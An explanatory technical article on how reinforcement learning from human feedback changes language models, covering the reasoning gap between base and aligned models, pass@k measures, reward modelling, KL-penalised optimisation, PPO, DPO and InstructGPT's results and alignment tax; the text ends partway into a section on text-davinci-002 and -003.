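# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and the reasoning gap between base and aligned language models

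## What is the reasoning gap between a base model and an aligned model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce the kind of answers people prefer, using their comparisons between answers. Developers apply it to a base model, which has learned to predict text by training on a very large collection of documents and continues whatever text it receives. The result is an aligned model, which follows instructions and behaves roughly as its developers intend, though "aligned" does not imply that its values are good. RLHF is one of several methods of post-training, which covers all training after the initial text-prediction phase.

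Aligned models usually do much better than their base models on problems that take several steps of inference. This difference is the reasoning gap. It is easy to observe but harder to interpret, because a base model's failure on a problem can have little to do with its ability to reason.

### One problem, two answers

Two-thirds of the students at a middle school take music, and 834 students take music. How many students does the school have? The solver has to see that 834 is two-thirds of an unknown total, halve it to get one-third (417), and multiply that by three to get 1,251.

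*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) prints two responses to this problem. One is a single incorrect line, "Answer: 1002". The other is 335 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). It restates the problem, states that the 834 music students make up two-thirds of the total, and calculates the correct answer.

Both responses came from the same base model, Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, although the bare number is a familiar kind of base-model output and the long response reads like that of a post-trained model. The researchers supplied the first few characters of each response, ending in "Answer" in one case and "Okay" in the other, and let the model continue.

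They also print a true before-and-after pair, on a different problem. The task is to square 3.6 and round the result up, then subtract the square of the number you get by rounding 3.6 up. The answer is 13 − 16 = −3. Without help, the base model got it wrong in all four of its attempts. A version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics wrote 2,110 tokens of working, checked its work several times, and reached −3. Only 9 of that version's 16 attempts were correct, and 6 hit the length limit. The reward in its training came from an automatic check of the final answer rather than from human preferences, so the example shows what post-training can do but not what RLHF does.

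### Why a base model continues instead of answering

Pretraining produces a base model. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable.

Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, works through the arithmetic with the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", counting each word as one token. The probability of the whole sentence is the probability of the first word, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on for nine words. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, all equally likely, the product is about 2.84 × 10⁻⁴¹. Numbers that small are awkward to handle, so training uses logarithms, which turn the product into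 a sum, and minimises the loss

L = −[log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + … + log p(token T | all earlier tokens)].

A model that guesses uniformly has a loss of about 10.4 per token, or 93 for the sentence, while one that has memorized the phrase has a loss near zero.

This objective trains the model to continue text plausibly, including when the text is a question, and makes no reference to questions, answers or truth. Patel points out that training data contains lists of questions, so a second question can be a good continuation of the first. Even when a base model answers, it may keep generating text after the answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave the large base model Llama 3.1 405B the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model correctly named George W. Bush, then continued with text about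 the governor of Florida, a deadline in gambling law, a convention on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009.

Whether a model solves a problem can also depend on chance. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a separate rule picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same model can solve a problem on one run and miss it on the next.

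### Worked examples and written steps

The oldest way around the continuation problem is few-shot prompting, which leaves the weights unchanged. The user puts several solved examples before the real question, so that the most plausible continuation is another solution in the same layout. One of the prompts that Wang and colleagues use contains four mathematics problems with worked solutions and final answers, followed by a new problem and the word "Solution:". The model is still continuing a document, so it may finish the solution and then write another problem. To prevent this, the researchers stop generation whenever a new "Problem:" heading appears.

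Few-shot prompts are still standard for testing base models. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) uses three question-and-answer pairs because base models do not reliably follow an instruction on its own. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), which compares how people and models describe abstract concepts, more than half of the base models' outputs were impossible to parse when the prompt had one example, so the researchers used three. The examples in a few-shot prompt may also influence the content of the output as well as its format. When the two added examples emphasised a particular category of answer, the base models' output shifted towards that category by 6 to 8 percentage points, compared with 3 to 4 for the instruction-tuned models.

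Examples in a prompt can also show a model how to reach an answer. A chain of thought is the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) asked a base model how many dozen eggs Claire eats in four weeks if she eats a three-egg omelet every morning. Under greedy decoding, the model answered "3". When the prompt included worked examples, the model wrote out 28 days, 84 eggs and 84 divided by 12, and reached the correct answer of 7.

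One explanation for the improvement is architectural. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, notes that a model passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each token it produces. If the answer has to appear in the first token or two, the model must do all the work in one or two passes. Writing out steps gives the model more passes, and later steps can draw on the text of earlier ones.

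Elicitation means getting a model to use an ability it already has, whether by prompting, a change in sampling or light training. The omelet case looks like a clear instance, since the examples did not contain the answer and the weights did not change. But Wang and Zhou think that on complex, artificial tasks, worked examples play more of a teaching role, with the model copying a method from the prompt.

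### What post-training adds to the procedure

Post-training changes the model's weights so that the user no longer needs a careful prompt. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, but on a much smaller and better set of texts. Developers also insert special markers that separate the user's words from the model's. In Patel's example, a pure text predictor given the phrase "alligator and crocodile" would continue the sentence, while a chat model treats the phrase as a request and describes the two animals.

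Reinforcement learning generally follows. In RLHF, the reward comes from a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or running tests on code. Lambert associates SFT mainly with format and instruction-following, preference training mainly with style, and RLVR with performance in domains where answers can be checked. A finished product may have gone through all of these stages, in which case we cannot tell which stage caused a difference just by comparing it with its base model.

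### Three different gaps

In its simplest sense, the "gap" can refer to ease of use, meaning whether the model answers the question at all. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured this separately from correctness by giving several base models 500 mathematics questions and having another model judge whether each response tried to answer the question or merely continued the text, regardless of quality. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when the question came in a template describing a conversation between a user and an assistant. The Qwen2.5 models answered every question without a template. Liu and colleagues suspect that the Qwen2.5 models' pretraining included questions joined to answers, which would make them "base" models only in a loose sense.

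A second meaning is single-attempt accuracy, or pass@1, which is the chance that one sampled answer is correct, averaged over a set of problems. This is close to what a user experiences, but it depends heavily on the prompt. In the same study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69% of a standard 500-problem test when given only the question, 62% when four worked examples came first, and none when the question was placed in a template that suited other models. The weights were the same each time, so a test using only that template would have shown a very large reasoning gap, most of it caused by the prompt.

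Researchers who compare base and trained models therefore try to use the same prompt for both. Yue and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. This is a sensible control, but it does not fully remove the problem, because the prompt was often part of the trained model's training but not the base model's.

The third meaning is coverage: which problems can the model solve if it gets many tries? The measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a single problem on which each independent attempt succeeds with probability p,

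pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that is right 20% of the time has a pass@16 of 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97%. A model that is right 1% of the time has a pass@16 of about 15% and a pass@256 of about 92%. If a model has no chance of being right, more attempts don't help.

Researchers don't know p, so they estimate pass@k from a sample of responses. Wang and colleagues draw 32 responses per problem and calculate how often a random 16 of them would include a correct one. If only one of the 32 is correct, the estimate is one half.

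Averages over many problems leave out a lot of detail. Suppose we compare a base model with two imaginary trained versions of it on a test of 100 problems.

| Model | Chance of success on each problem | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20% on all 100 | 20% | 97% |
| Trained version A | 80% on all 100 | 80% | almost 100% |
| Trained version B | 95% on 80 problems, 0% on 20 | 76% | 80% |

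When each question is asked once, A and B perform about equally well, and both do far better than the base model. But B can no longer solve 20 problems that the base model could solve given many attempts. Conversely, if training raises the success rate on a problem from zero to 1%, pass@1 on that problem barely changes, but pass@256 rises from zero to 92%. Training can also make a model easier to use without improving its ability. A model that starts answering questions instead of continuing their text will score higher on any test, even if a few examples in the prompt would have produced the same answers before training.

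Coverage can overstate a model's reasoning ability because some correct answers are lucky guesses. On a question with four options, blind guessing has a pass@16 of 99%. Lucky guesses are less likely on problems with open-ended numerical answers. Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, read through 50 correct solutions to word problems and found only one that had reached the right number by wrong reasoning. However, those solutions came from single attempts, and there is more reason to doubt the reasoning behind a correct answer when a model succeeds only once in several hundred tries.

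Coverage also matters for training, because a model can't learn from a reward for correct answers on problems where it never samples one. Liu and colleagues therefore measured pass@8 in base models to gauge whether reinforcement learning could get started.

### Created or elicited?

The reasoning gap has two competing explanations. One is that post-training teaches the model ways of solving problems that it did not learn in pretraining. The other is that post-training elicits a reasoning ability the model already gained in pretraining, so that the model uses it more often.

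The two accounts make different predictions about coverage. If post-training creates ability, the trained model should solve some problems that the base model cannot solve in any number of samples. If post-training elicits existing ability, the base model should catch up as the number of samples, k, grows, and simple measures such as a better prompt should recover much of the gain. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research on this point and describes published work on both sides.

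Part of the dispute is about what counts as having an ability. Wang and colleagues distinguish what a model can do from what it is likely to do, and they warn that seeing a behaviour after post-training does not prove it was absent before. But a model that succeeds once in a million attempts needs roughly 700,000 samples for an even chance of one success, far more than researchers normally draw. Whether such a model has the ability is partly a matter of definition, but a user who asks once will almost never see it succeed. Similarly, a base model might manage every step of a solution separately but almost never combine them, and it is debatable whether training it to do so adds anything new.

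The answer may also differ between kinds of post-training. Yue et al. and Wang et al. ran their experiments on RLVR, which rewards only correct answers. RLHF rewards answers that people are likely to prefer, which can be wrong, so its effect on reasoning needs separate evidence.

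## How does training on human feedback change a model's answers?

Most accounts of RLHF follow the recipe that OpenAI used to turn its base model GPT-3 into the instruction-following InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers that people had written. They then asked people to rank the model's answers, trained a reward model on the rankings, and used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. The objective in this last step has an exact mathematical solution, so we can work out how ideal training would change a model's answers and compare that with what real training does.

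### From backflips to summaries

Modern RLHF began with simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate or define, such as a robot's backflip. They showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. One neural network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the reward for a second network that controlled the robot. Both networks trained at the same time, and people judged new clips as the robot's behaviour changed. They judged less than 1% of that behaviour, and about an hour of their time was enough to train a behaviour such as a backflip.

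In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used human feedback to train GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. Only about 5,000 comparisons, in which a person picked the best of four continuations, were enough to make the model continue stories in a cheerful tone. Summarising was harder. After 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, possibly because some labellers judged accuracy quickly by checking whether a summary was copied.

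A later OpenAI team worked more closely with its labellers and collected comparisons in large batches. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained on these comparisons, wrote summaries of Reddit posts that labellers preferred to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger with supervised fine-tuning only, the figure was 43%.

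### The three steps of InstructGPT

InstructGPT extended the method from single tasks to almost anything OpenAI's customers typed. About 40 contractors supplied the human input.

| Step | Prompts from contractors | Prompts from customers | What contractors did for each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | Wrote an answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | Ranked 4 to 9 answers |
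| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The written answers averaged 38 tokens for the contractors' own prompts and 88 for the customers', while the worked solution to the school-music problem above ran to 335. Imitating such short answers would give a model little practice at writing out long chains of steps. The choice of tasks also suggests little such practice. Among the customer prompts used for the reward model, 46% asked for generated text such as a story, and none of the ten categories Ouyang and colleagues used to sort the prompts was for mathematics.

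Ranking collects comparisons efficiently, since ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. The reward model predicted the preferences of contractors in its training data with 72% accuracy and those of other contractors with 70%.

The reinforcement learning step needed no new human judgements. InstructGPT generated about 256,000 answers, roughly eight for each prompt, and the reward model scored them. For the largest version, this step took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3.

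Later training recipes use more preference data. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts the preference data at around 100,000 items for InstructGPT and around a million for Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024. He adds that much of the feedback now comes from AI models instead of humans.

### Turning rankings into a reward

A ranking shows which answer a person liked better, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, supplies the link. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score and that people's choices depend on the difference between scores:

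P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)).

Here x is the prompt, r(x, A) is the score, or reward, of answer A, and exp is the exponential function. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

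To build the reward model, developers take a language model and replace its last layer, so that it outputs one number instead of probabilities for the next token. For each pair of answers, training reduces the loss

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the answer the labeller preferred (the winner) and y_l is the one the labeller rejected (the loser). If the reward model scores the winner one point higher, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the winner one point lower, the loss is 1.31.

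Only the differences between scores matter, so the scores have no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues shifted them so that the answers contractors wrote had an average score of zero. The scores also reflect how consistently people prefer an answer, which is different from how much better it is. If nearly everyone picks answer A over answer B because its layout is slightly clearer, A will score much higher.

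### Reward minus a penalty

Researchers call the language model in training the policy and write π(y | x) for the probability it gives to answer y after prompt x. Reinforcement learning tries to maximise

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

E[r(x, y)] is the average reward over the training prompts, with answers sampled from the policy. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model that reinforcement learning started from, usually the one that supervised fine-tuning produced. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved away from it:

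KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)],

where the average is again over the policy's own answers. The divergence is zero when the two models are identical, and it grows as the policy favours answers to which the reference model gave low probability. The number β sets the size of the penalty. InstructGPT's full objective had one more term, for predicting ordinary pretraining text, which reduced the losses that RLHF had caused on some standard language tests.

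Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing into one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more trustworthy. The penalty would still be needed if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that a policy that maximises reward alone gives all its probability to the top-scoring answer, or to several if they tie.

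### A worked example

Suppose the reference model answers a mathematics question correctly 20% of the time, a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0, and β is 0.5. This kind of reward belongs to RLVR, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. RLHF has the same objective and differs only in the source of the reward, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) explains.

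Leaving the model unchanged gives an average reward of 0.20 and no penalty, so J = 0.20. Making it right every time raises the average reward to 1, but the KL divergence is then log(1/0.2), or 1.61, and subtracting half of that brings J back to 0.20. J is highest between these extremes, with a value of 0.35 if the model is right 40% of the time, 0.41 at 65% and 0.33 at 90%.

The peak at 65% follows from a general formula for the best possible policy:

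π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. For a single prompt, the objective can take the form

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The policy has no effect on β log Z(x), and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π*.

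In the example, exp(1/0.5) is 7.39 and exp(0) is 1. Multiplying by these factors raises the weight of right answers from 0.2 to 1.48 and leaves the weight of wrong answers at 0.8. Dividing by the total, 2.28, gives right answers a 65% share. The table shows the same calculation for other starting points and for a weaker penalty.

| Chance of a right answer before training | Ideal result, β = 0.5 | Ideal result, β = 0.1 |
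|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65% | 99.98% |
| 1% | 7% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 96% |
| 1 in a million | 7 in a million | 2% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ideal training on this objective reweights the answers that the starting model can already produce. It cannot add an answer whose probability was zero. It also keeps the proportions among equally rewarded answers. For example, if a short correct solution was three times as likely as an equally rewarded long one before training, it is still three times as likely afterwards. Korbak and colleagues describe the process as Bayesian updating, in which the starting model supplies the initial probabilities and the rewards act as evidence about which answers are good.

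They also note that filtering can approximate the same result without training. In the example, we could sample from the starting model and keep every right answer and a random 13.5% of the wrong ones. Of the remaining answers, 65% would be right. The filter needs the same reward signal as training, but it shows that everything in the result comes from the starting model.

The right-hand column shows that this adjustment can be large. With β at 0.1, an answer that came up once in a thousand attempts becomes the usual one. Real training runs have moved models about this far. When Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write cheerful continuations, they adjusted β to hold the KL divergence at about 10. An average log ratio of 10 means that a typical continuation from the trained model, only about 24 tokens long, was roughly exp(10), or 22,000, times as probable as it had been before training.

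Reweighting also affects the measures of the reasoning gap. If the reward is for correctness, the ideal policy has a higher pass@1 and pass@k on every problem where the starting model's chance of a right answer was above zero and below 100%. If the reward is for what people prefer, right answers become more common only to the extent that they score better than wrong ones. In practice, the starting model's chance is rarely zero, since a language model gives nearly every string of tokens some tiny probability, so the more useful question is whether a right answer is likely enough for training to find.

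### What PPO does

Developers can't calculate the ideal policy directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. Instead, they approach it in small steps. For InstructGPT, they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm.

In each round, the policy answers a batch of prompts (512 for InstructGPT) and the reward model scores the answers. Another network, the value function, estimates how much reward to expect. The advantage is the reward an answer received minus the expected reward. The update changes the weights to make the tokens in an answer more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The model learns only from the scores of its own answers, not from better answers that someone else wrote, as it would in supervised fine-tuning.

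One batch is a small sample, so a large change based on it can make the model worse. PPO therefore tracks the ratio between each token's new probability and its probability at the start of the round. Once the ratio has moved by a set amount, often 20%, in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further doesn't improve the training objective. For example, if a token in a good answer started with a probability of 10%, raising it above 12% adds nothing to the objective.

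In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) tested this clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks. They scaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best run scored 1. The average score was 0.82 with a 20% limit and −0.39 with no limit. The second average was negative because training on one task produced a policy that did far worse than random.

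Clipping limits how far the policy moves in one round, but it would not prevent thirteen successive increases of 20%, which would multiply a token's probability by more than ten. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference model over the whole run.

Ziegler and colleagues tested how close PPO comes to the ideal policy using a known reward, the output of a program that classifies text as positive or negative. They estimated the best achievable reward by sampling many continuations from the starting model and reweighting them with the formula. After 2 million training continuations, PPO was still well short of the optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap. The formula was therefore a fair guide to where training was heading, at least for a small model that stayed fairly close to its starting point. The researchers could not make the comparison for larger departures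 because it required too many samples.

InstructGPT's training probably stopped far from its theoretical optimum. Its penalty coefficient, β, was 0.02. At the optimum, a one-point lead in reward would therefore multiply an answer's relative odds by exp(50), or about 5 × 10²¹, and the model would give almost nothing but top-scoring answers. With such a weak penalty, the outcome depends heavily on how long training lasts.

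### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same optimum but needs neither a separate reward model nor any sampling during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took the formula for the ideal policy and solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is impractical to calculate, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z(x) cancels out. Putting the policy in training in place of π* then turns the reward-model loss into a loss for the policy itself:

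loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]).

Suppose β is 0.5, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. The implied difference in reward is 0.5 × log 4, or 0.69, which corresponds to a 67% chance that a person prefers the first answer. If labellers choose it 90% of the time, DPO will keep widening the difference by making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The updates are largest for pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round.

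DPO is equivalent to RLHF in theory, if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the data are plentiful. In practice, DPO usually works from a fixed collection of answers, while PPO keeps generating and scoring new ones. Lambert estimates that DPO achieves 80% or more of the final performance with far fewer resources, and says it was the dominant method for open models in 2024.

### Beyond a fixed list of answers

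The formula treats each prompt as a separate list of answers and adjusts the probabilities in each list exactly. Real training can achieve less. InstructGPT learned from only about eight of its own answers per prompt. If a right answer has a 0.1% chance, the ideal policy would make it seven times as likely, but eight attempts will include it less than 1% of the time.

Developers can achieve more by repeating the last two steps, which Ouyang and colleagues note can be done continuously. Each cycle collects new rankings of the latest policy's answers, then trains against a new reward model. If developers also replace the reference model with the latest policy each time, the effects of the cycles multiply. With β at 0.5, a right answer that started with a probability of 0.1% would ideally reach 0.7% after one cycle, 5% after two and 29% after three. An answer with a probability of exactly zero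 would stay at zero. But each cycle samples from a changed model, so an answer that was too rare to be sampled at first may appear later and earn a reward.

A more basic reason to doubt the picture of a fixed list is that a language model computes the probabilities of all its answers from the same weights. An update that makes one answer more likely therefore also changes the probabilities of answers to other prompts, including answers that the policy never sampled in training. Korbak and colleagues point out that the network may be unable to represent the ideal policy, in which case training can only approximate it.

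Experiments show these wider effects. Stiennon and colleagues trained their summariser only on Reddit posts, yet its summaries of news articles were almost as good as human-written ones. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned InstructGPT on prompts that were more than 96% English. When asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 wrote more story prompts, while InstructGPT began a story. InstructGPT also answered questions about code more reliably than GPT-3, although code was rare in its fine-tuning data. These examples came from a few hand-picked prompts, and GPT-3 could do such tasks with more careful prompting. They show that a general tendency to follow instructions carried over, but not that the model gained new skill in French or programming.

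A general tendency could still make a large difference to reasoning. If the starting model had an even chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, it would solve a 20-step problem about once in a million attempts. If training on other, easier problems raised its reliability to 90% per step, it would solve the same problem 12% of the time, even though that problem never appeared in training. The formula allows this change because the starting model's chance of success is above zero, but a pass@k test with a few hundred samples would almost certainly have scored that model at zero.

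## What did human feedback add to GPT-3?

InstructGPT is the cleanest historical test of what human feedback added to GPT-3, because OpenAI started from GPT-3, kept its architecture and changed only the training after pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters to GPT-3 models of the same sizes. The differences therefore come from post-training, which included supervised fine-tuning as well as RLHF.

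### What the labellers preferred

Labellers preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT model to those from the largest GPT-3 model, which has more than 100 times as many parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time (±3 points).

Part of this lead reflects GPT-3's trouble with bare instructions, so the researchers also compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 given a few-shot prompt. Two of them spent an hour each looking for good prompts, and they kept the one that led GPT-3 to produce the answers the reward model scored highest. Labellers still preferred InstructGPT, but only 71% (±4 points) of the time. On the Bradley-Terry scale, its lead shrank from 1.7 points to 0.9, so two hours of prompt-writing removed about half of the gap. RLHF did add something beyond imitation, since labellers preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time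 to a model of the same size trained with supervised fine-tuning alone.

The judges included the contractors who had supplied the training data, so the researchers repeated the comparison with a second group who had not. Both groups favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. The test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not used in training. Because these customers were writing for an early version of InstructGPT, their prompts could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

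The kind of prompt matters more to the question of reasoning than the choice of judge. About 57% of the customer prompts asked for open-ended generation or brainstorming, such as a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. Only about 18% asked for classification or the answer to a question. Labellers looked for answers that were truthful, harmless and clear, did what the user intended, and didn't ramble. A model can improve on all of these without getting better at multi-step inference, so the 85% figure measures usefulness much more than reasoning.

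Another of the team's experiments supports the same conclusion. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0. Both are collections of public language tasks phrased as instructions, and they lean towards tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Training on a million examples, many of them with right answers, improved responses to customers' requests less than training on far fewer examples that resembled those requests.

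InstructGPT also made up information less often than GPT-3 (21% of the time, compared with 41%) on closed-domain tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. This should help with any problem in which an invented number would ruin the result, although a model can still draw the wrong conclusion from facts it has copied correctly.

Some of InstructGPT's mistakes were failures of judgement that its fluent style made less obvious. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model replied that some experts believe it helps the brain come out of its altered state. When they asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it did not predict an outcome and listed complete obliteration as one of several possibilities. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate known weaknesses. They suspect that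 the model gave the sock answer because too few training prompts contained false premises, and that it hedged about the pumpkin because they had told labellers to reward humility.

### A small fraction of the computing

OpenAI measured the cost of training in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a whole day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. For the models with 175 billion weights, the figures were:

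| Training | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| RLHF | 60 | 1.6% |

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for the kinds of tasks their customers had, it was better to spend more on aligning existing models than on training larger ones.

The small amount of computing used in post-training also bears on whether it creates abilities or elicits them. So little training is more likely to have changed which existing skills GPT-3 used than to have taught it a broad range of new ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because the amount of computing is a poor measure of how much a model has learned. A little well-chosen training could in principle teach something that much more text prediction had missed.

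### The alignment tax

RLHF also made the model worse at some things. Researchers call such a loss an alignment tax, and OpenAI worried about it because it gives developers a reason to use more capable but less aligned models. The losses appeared on four public tests:

- SQuAD asks questions about a background passage, some of which the passage does not answer.
- DROP asks questions that require simple operations on a passage, such as comparing or counting.
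- HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene.
- The translation test is from French to English.

The table gives results for the largest models. "RLHF" is the plain version of the method, and the last column is the version OpenAI called InstructGPT, which mixed in ordinary pretraining text. Higher scores are better, and the scales differ between tests.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
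|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, no examples | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD, with examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, no examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag, no examples | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag, with examples | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Translation, no examples | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Translation, with examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

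DROP is the closest of these to a test of reasoning. One question gives the percentage of a city's population in each of several age groups and asks which group had the second most people. The right answer is "25 to 44". The score depends on how much the wording of the model's answer overlaps with the reference answer, so a model that gives the right answer in a full sentence may lose marks.

This probably explains much of the drop in the no-examples row. Supervised fine-tuning cut the score by almost 12 points when the model saw only the question, but didn't lower it when the prompt contained four other passages with questions and answers, so the model still had the ability. Plain RLHF, however, left the model 7.5 points below GPT-3 even with examples. Mixing in pretraining text reduced that loss to 2 points. On the most reasoning-like of the four tests, human feedback brought no gain and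 probably a small loss.

There are two reasons not to read too much into this. First, the researchers cut off every answer at the first line break, which left little room for a chain of thought, so we can't tell from the scores whether RLHF affected reasoning in writing. Second, RLHF improved the results on RTE, a yes-or-no test of whether a conclusion follows from a short passage. For example, if a passage describes a maglev train system as technically ready for commercial use, can we conclude that maglev is in commercial use? With examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, scored 61%, the supervised model 70% and InstructGPT 77%. But the test has only 277 questions, and the version of GPT-3 with 6 billion weights scored 68%. The largest GPT-3 therefore probably had more ability than its score suggests, and some of InstructGPT's gain may have come from making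 better use of that ability.

### How pretraining text reduced the tax

OpenAI called the repaired method PPO-ptx. For every generated answer that the reward model scores, PPO-ptx also trains on eight samples of GPT-3's pretraining text, using the ordinary next-token loss. This adds the term γ E[log π(pretraining text)] to the RLHF objective, and OpenAI set the weight γ to 27.8. The new term had little effect on labellers' preferences. It reduced the drops in score on all four tests and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. Some of the tax remained, since translation scores were still about 3 to 5 points below GPT-3's, and SQuAD recovered fully only when the prompt included examples.

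A stronger KL penalty also keeps the policy near its starting point, but it did not fully restore scores on DROP and SQuAD. The researchers tested this on the smallest model, using GPT-3 as the reference and raising β to 100 times its usual value, which sharply reduced the reward. The scores probably didn't fully recover because the KL penalty applies only to the policy's answers to the training prompts, while the pretraining term directly limits how the model's behaviour changes on other kinds of text. Even with the pretraining term, the smallest model's scores on DROP and SQuAD slipped from above GPT-3's to slightly below when the researchers doubled the length of training.

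The repair may also account for most of the computing that RLHF used. InstructGPT trained on eight samples of pretraining text for each of its roughly 256,000 training answers, or about 2 million samples in all. If each sample filled the model's 2,000-token window, processing them would have taken about 50 of RLHF's 60 petaflop/s-days, by a common rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. Learning from human preferences would then have taken less computing than keeping the abilities GPT-3 already had.

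### text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003

A second comparison is between two later OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. According to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), OpenAI released code-davinci-002, a model for writing code, in 2022 and used it as the base for the GPT-3.5 series. OpenAI used supervised fine-tuning to produce text-davinci-002 and RLHF to produce text-davinci-003, which it released a few days before ChatGPT.

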